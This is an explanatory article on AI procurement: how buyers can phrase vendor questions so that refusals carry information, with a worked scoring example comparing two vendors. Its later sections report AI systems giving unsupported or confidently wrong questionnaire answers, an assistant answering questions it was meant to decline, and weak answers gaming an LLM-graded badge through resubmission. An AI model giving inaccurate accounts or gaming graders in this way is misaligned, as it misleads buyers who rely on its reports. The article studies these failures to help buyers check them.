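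An agency can reject a bid if the vendor does not supply what the agency requires. Under long-standing procurement practice, the bidder must submit adequate information, and the agency does not have to prove that the product is bad. After a purchase, the agency can cancel the contract if the vendor breaches the neutrality terms and does not correct the breach in the time allowed. The executive order requires contracts to make the vendor pay for removing its model after such a cancellation.

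Stricter rules apply when an agency uses AI for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Another OMB memo, M-25-21 of April 2025, requires agencies to test such systems before use, assess their impact and monitor them. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system unless a senior official grants a waiver. If the agency has no access to the code, model or data, it can test the system by sending queries and examining the outputs, much as a bank can. An agency can therefore still buy from a vendor that says nothing about its training data, but if the vendor also refuses to allow testing, the agency may be unable to use the product lawfully.

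Governments sometimes exclude a developer no matter how it answers their questions. In October 2026, Punto Informatico's *Ban di DeepSeek in tutti i sistemi federali negli USA* reported a ban on DeepSeek across US federal systems. Several American agencies had already blocked it, partly because they feared that Chinese intelligence services could obtain its users' data. A better model card would not have removed that fear, so DeepSeek has little reason to write one for US agencies. Its failure to answer them would therefore now tell us almost nothing about its models.

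## How to ask so that a refusal is informative

Most buyers can offer a developer some reason to answer, unlike the US agencies that have banned DeepSeek. They will learn most from a refusal if the question comes close to meeting the conditions for unraveling. The developer must know the answer, a safe developer must be able to give it easily, and outsiders must be able to check it.

### Three weak questions, rewritten

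Many common questions fail at least one of these tests, but a buyer can often fix them by asking for less.

| Subject | Weak question | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Has anyone tested the system for safety? | Which outside organisations tested this version of the model before release? Give the dates, what each one tested and a contact who can confirm it, or write "none". |
| Training data | What data did you use to train the model? | Please send the summary of training data that you or the model's developer has published. If there isn't one, list the ten largest datasets, with each one's owner, collection period and approximate size. |
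| Incidents | Have you had any AI safety incidents? | In the past 12 months, have you warned customers about a fault in this product, or withdrawn a feature or version because of one? Send each notice, or write "none". |

The ACLU's questionnaire includes a version of the weak question about testing, a yes-or-no item on whether the system has undergone red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, or similar tests. A company could truthfully tick "yes" if one employee spent an afternoon trying to trick the system. But elsewhere on the form the ACLU requests copies of any red-teaming analyses, so it can follow up if a vendor ticks "yes" and sends nothing. The rewritten question goes further by requesting the testers' names, so the buyer can check the answer with them.

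Since January 2026, a California law called AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Competitors and people suing over copyright can already read a published summary, so the company loses nothing by sending it. The law firm Weil's *Draft Internal Questionnaire for Cal. AB 2013 Disclosures* (2025) lists facts that a company should gather for the summary, including who owns each dataset, whether the company bought or licensed it, when the data was collected and a range for its size. A range is easier to produce than an exact figure and reveals less.

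Vendors may define "incident" differently. One may count every wrong answer, while another counts only failures that reached the newspapers, so the vendor with better records looks worse. Asking whether the vendor has warned customers about a fault is clearer, because the vendor knows whether it sent a warning and other customers can produce their copies. This question will still miss any fault that the vendor never told customers about, so the buyer should also put a duty to report faults in the contract.

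Vendors can fully answer the questions about testing and incidents by writing "none", so the buyer doesn't have to wonder whether a blank answer means "none".

### Asking for a reason

Buyers can learn more from a refusal if they require a reason for it. The ACLU does this for missing model cards and other missing documents, including records of how often a system makes things up, studies of whether it leaks personal information, and licences for training data. Buyers can act on a reason, and a vendor that cannot give one looks worse than one that can.

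| Vendor's reason | Buyer's next step |
|---|---|
| We don't have the information | Ask who does, as the FMTI team requires developers to say |
| We have never measured it | Ask the vendor to measure it, or run a test |
| Competitors could use it | Offer to read it in confidence |
| A contract prevents us from sharing it | Ask to see the clause, or ask the other party for permission |
| The question does not apply | Ask what it is about the product that makes the question irrelevant |

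### Offering confidentiality before counting a refusal

A refusal can be much stronger evidence of risk if the developer was offered a confidential way to answer. In the hypothetical market, 24 safe developers and 12 risky ones refused to answer. Suppose the buyer then offers all 36 a confidentiality agreement, and 20 of the safe developers and four of the risky ones accept and answer. Four safe developers and eight risky ones still refuse, so a developer that still refuses has a 67% chance of being risky, up from 33%. The likelihood ratio rises from 2 to 8.

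These numbers are invented, and the real effect depends on how many safe developers were worried about publicity. The buyer must also be able to keep its promise of secrecy. A city housing office, for example, may have to release documents under public-records law, so it should check before it makes that promise. It could instead ask an outside expert to read the vendor's test results and report only whether the error rate is below an agreed limit.

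### Asking for existing documents

Sending an existing document is usually less work for a vendor than writing a new description, and it can save the buyer time too. In ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), 63% of organisations said assessing one vendor took their staff more than 40 hours, and 28% said it took more than 160.

An existing document, such as a test report a vendor wrote for its own engineers, can also be better evidence because the vendor did not write it to please this buyer. The buyer should check the report's date and which model version it covers. A Cloud Security Alliance post warns that a vendor's answers describe a single moment and may be out of date before the buyer starts using the product.

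### Comparing with similar companies

A refusal means little if nearly every similar company refuses too. Respondents to the ProcessUnity survey said that on average 27% of their vendors never replied to an assessment, so a missing reply is not unusual. But that figure covers all kinds of vendors, and a buyer needs to know how often similar companies refuse to answer a particular question.

One small buyer will not see enough replies to tell how informative a refusal is. Ten housing offices that ask the same five questions could pool their records, and they would need to share only which questions each vendor refused, not the confidential answers. Anyone buying directly from a large developer can start with the published results of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI).

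### Following up once

Some questions are left blank by accident. The form may have gone to someone who has left the company, or the one person who knew the answer may have been on holiday. In the ProcessUnity survey, 60% of organisations typically waited four months or longer for replies.

A useful reminder goes to a named person, lists only the missing answers, and includes a deadline and how the buyer will treat any answer still blank after it. If the vendor still doesn't answer, the buyer can reasonably assume that it has decided not to. Further reminders would take more time and might only pressure the vendor into giving a vague answer.

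### Getting a third party to confirm

An outside organisation's confirmation is valuable only if that organisation did its own checks. Many buyers stop asking questions once they receive a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses a company's security controls. In 2026, anonymous accusers challenged the reports of companies that used Delve, an American start-up that automates this kind of paperwork. DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* that the start-up invented evidence and that auditors approved it without proper checks.

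Corporate Compliance Insights describes DeepDelver as a group of former customers and reports its claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, denied the allegations and called them "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. The security research firm IANS warns in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that companies that relied on flawed certificates may themselves face legal trouble.

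Whoever is right about Delve, a buyer can contact the auditor directly, ask what it examined, and find out who chose and paid it. If a developer names an outside tester for its model, the buyer should get the contact details from the tester's own website, not from the developer.

### Two vendors and five questions

Suppose the housing office is choosing between two vendors, Alder and Birch, which both license their models from a developer. It asks each vendor five questions, offers confidentiality and sends one reminder. Other housing offices have already asked 20 similar vendors the same questions.

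| Question | Similar vendors that refused, out of 20 | Alder | Birch | Weight of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model and version does the product use? | 1 | Answered | Refused | 0.95 |
| How many letters had a wrong sum in your last test? | 3 | Answered | Refused | 0.85 |
| What instructions does the product give the model? | 14 | Refused | Answered | 0.30 |
| Where did the model's training data come from? | 16 | Refused | Answered | 0.20 |
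| What did the model's safety tests find, in full? | 18 | Refused | Answered | 0.10 |

Birch refused two questions and Alder refused three, but Alder looks better once each refusal is weighted by how unusual it is. The weight is the share of similar vendors that answered the question, so refusing a question that 19 out of 20 of them answered adds 0.95 points. Alder scores 0.6 and Birch 1.8, and a lower score means fewer unusual refusals.

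This is a little unfair to Birch, which gets no credit for answering three questions that most vendors refuse. The office could give credit for each answer equal to the share of similar vendors that refused to answer that question. Birch would then earn 2.4 points and Alder 0.2, leaving Birch on −0.6 and Alder on 0.4, which would put Birch ahead again.

But the office cannot check what Birch wrote about training data and safety tests, because Birch will not say which model it is describing. If only checkable answers earn credit, Birch gets 0.7 for its instructions, which it can show the office in a demonstration. Its score is then 1.1, well behind Alder's 0.4. Which vendor comes out ahead therefore depends on how the office treats answers it cannot check.

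The scores also measure only how unusual a vendor's refusals are. Alder loses just 0.1 for withholding the safety results, but the office knows no more about them than if Alder had lost a full point. The office needs a separate list of what it still doesn't know and a way to deal with each item.

The office can start by running the product on 1,000 old letters for which it knows the correct rent. Alder says that it found four wrong sums in 2,000 letters, and at that rate the office should find about two. If it finds ten, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, and Alder's figure probably does not hold for the office's own records.

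The office can make up for the missing safety results by limiting what the product does. It lets the software draft letters but not send them, and keeps tenants' bank details out of its reach. The office uses the contract to address the other two gaps. In it, Alder agrees to pay for any copyright claims over the training data and to give notice before changing the instructions.

The office turns Birch down. It could test Birch's product too, but if Birch won't name the model even in confidence, the office wouldn't know when Birch had replaced the model and the test results were out of date. The product may still be accurate and safe, but the office has no way to keep checking.

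### The burden on small companies

One objection is that long questionnaires favour large firms, which can employ people to fill them in. The forms also tend to grow. The ACLU's had 49 numbered questions in June 2025 and 53 in October, after the organisation added a section on environmental effects. *Answering "Dumb Security Questionnaires"* (ramimac, 2024), a guide to completing such forms, jokes about companies that run entirely on rented cloud computers and still spend hours on questions about touring their data centre.

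A buyer can reduce the burden by asking only questions whose answers could change its decision. These questions will differ between buyers. The ACLU's form reflects its own ethical principles, so the ACLU may reject a product over its carbon footprint or the treatment of the people who labelled its training data. A housing office worried about wrong sums could leave those questions out. It should also compare a small vendor's refusals with those of other small vendors. Five questions will still take up a larger share of a start-up's time than of a large company's.

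### Vague and false answers

Another objection is that penalizing silence will lead vendors to write something vague or untrue. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) drew on earlier security assessments to write realistic sample answers, and found that business partners generally described their security positively. One sample answer reads: "The company maintains a comprehensive and detailed inventory of assets." Almost any company could write that, and a buyer who penalized only blank answers would give it full marks.

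Automated scoring may make the problem worse. In June 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched Valid-AI-ted, which uses a language model to grade vendors' answers to its security questionnaire. The vendor privately receives a score for each question and earns a public badge if it passes. Alliance members can resubmit as often as they like, and other companies can do so up to ten times. If a weak set of answers had a one-in-five chance of passing each time, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give it an 89% chance of earning the badge.

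The alliance presents resubmission as a way for companies to improve. Some will fix their security between attempts, but others may change only their wording and get the same badge. The alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* offers a stronger option for AI services that combines a passing score with a third-party audit. A buyer could also ask to see the vendor's first score report along with the one that passed.

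False answers need a larger penalty than refusals. Suppose a buyer deducts one point for a refusal and checks a fifth of all answers thoroughly enough to catch any lie. The buyer must then deduct more than five points for each lie it catches, or the vendor will do better on average by lying than by refusing. In practice, the buyer can make the answers part of the contract and reserve the right to cancel if one proves false.

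### Penalties for candour

Developers can also attract criticism by being candid, as OpenAI did over the timing of its outside testing. A buyer can avoid discouraging candour by scoring openness and results separately.

A vendor that writes "none" when asked about outside testing gets full marks for openness and no marks for testing. On questions that a safe company could easily answer, an admission should never score lower than a refusal. The buyer may still have to reject a vendor that admits to an error rate of one letter in 20, because that is too high for rent demands. But if a rival refused to give its error rate, the buyer should test the rival's product before buying it instead.

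### Answers written by language models

Language models now write some of the answers, so a reply may not show what anyone at the company knows. Security Boulevard's *TPRM in the AI Era* (2026), a syndicated post from a company that sells vendor monitoring, relays a prediction by the research firm Gartner that by 2028, 70% of organisations and their vendors will use generative AI on both sides of the assessment process. In the ProcessUnity survey, 44% of organisations already used AI to support their assessments of vendors.

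A mistake by one of these tools can spread through a whole form. SecurityPal's *Everyone Measures AI Accuracy. We Measured What the Experts Did With It* (2026) describes a tool that wrongly answered "no" to a question about whether a service included any AI, then gave 13 more wrong answers to questions that depended on the first. It reported 72% confidence in the first answer and 90% in the later ones. Across the form, the correlation between its confidence and its accuracy was only 0.15. This is one questionnaire, chosen by a company that sells human-reviewed answers, but it shows why a buyer shouldn't treat 14 consistent answers as 14 independent pieces of evidence.

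*Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues, 2025) reports a more systematic test of an assistant that an investment fund used to search the documents of companies it might buy. The assistant was given 300 documents from one company and answered each of 121 questions 20 times. Human reviewers checked a sample and found that 12% to 20% of sentences, depending on the subject, contained something the cited documents did not support. Only 32% of the sampled answers to questions about information technology stayed entirely on the subject, although that sample had just 30 answers.

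The researchers deliberately included 22 questions that the assistant should have declined, but it answered some of them. If a vendor's tool did the same, the buyer would get false answers in place of the non-answers it hoped to interpret. The assistant ran on GPT-4, which is several generations old, so current tools probably make fewer of these mistakes.

Buyers can borrow the researchers' method by asking about a feature the product doesn't have. If the vendor describes the feature in detail, nobody has read the answers properly. The buyer can also require a named employee to sign the form, which gives somebody at the vendor a reason to check it. Asking for existing documents also helps, since a language model can write a plausible description of a test much more easily than a report that the tester will confirm.

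Automated tools that buyers use to read answers also have weaknesses. When Martinon and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, judge the answers about information technology, it rated about twice as many fully relevant as the human reviewers did. *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026) tested several models on audits under IT-Grundschutz, a German security standard. The models could find relevant passages, but they could not tell a document that mentioned a security measure from one that proved the company had put it in place. The test included older and smaller models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, so stronger ones may do better. Until a buyer has tested whether its own tool can make this distinction, an employee should read the evidence behind any answer that could decide the purchase.
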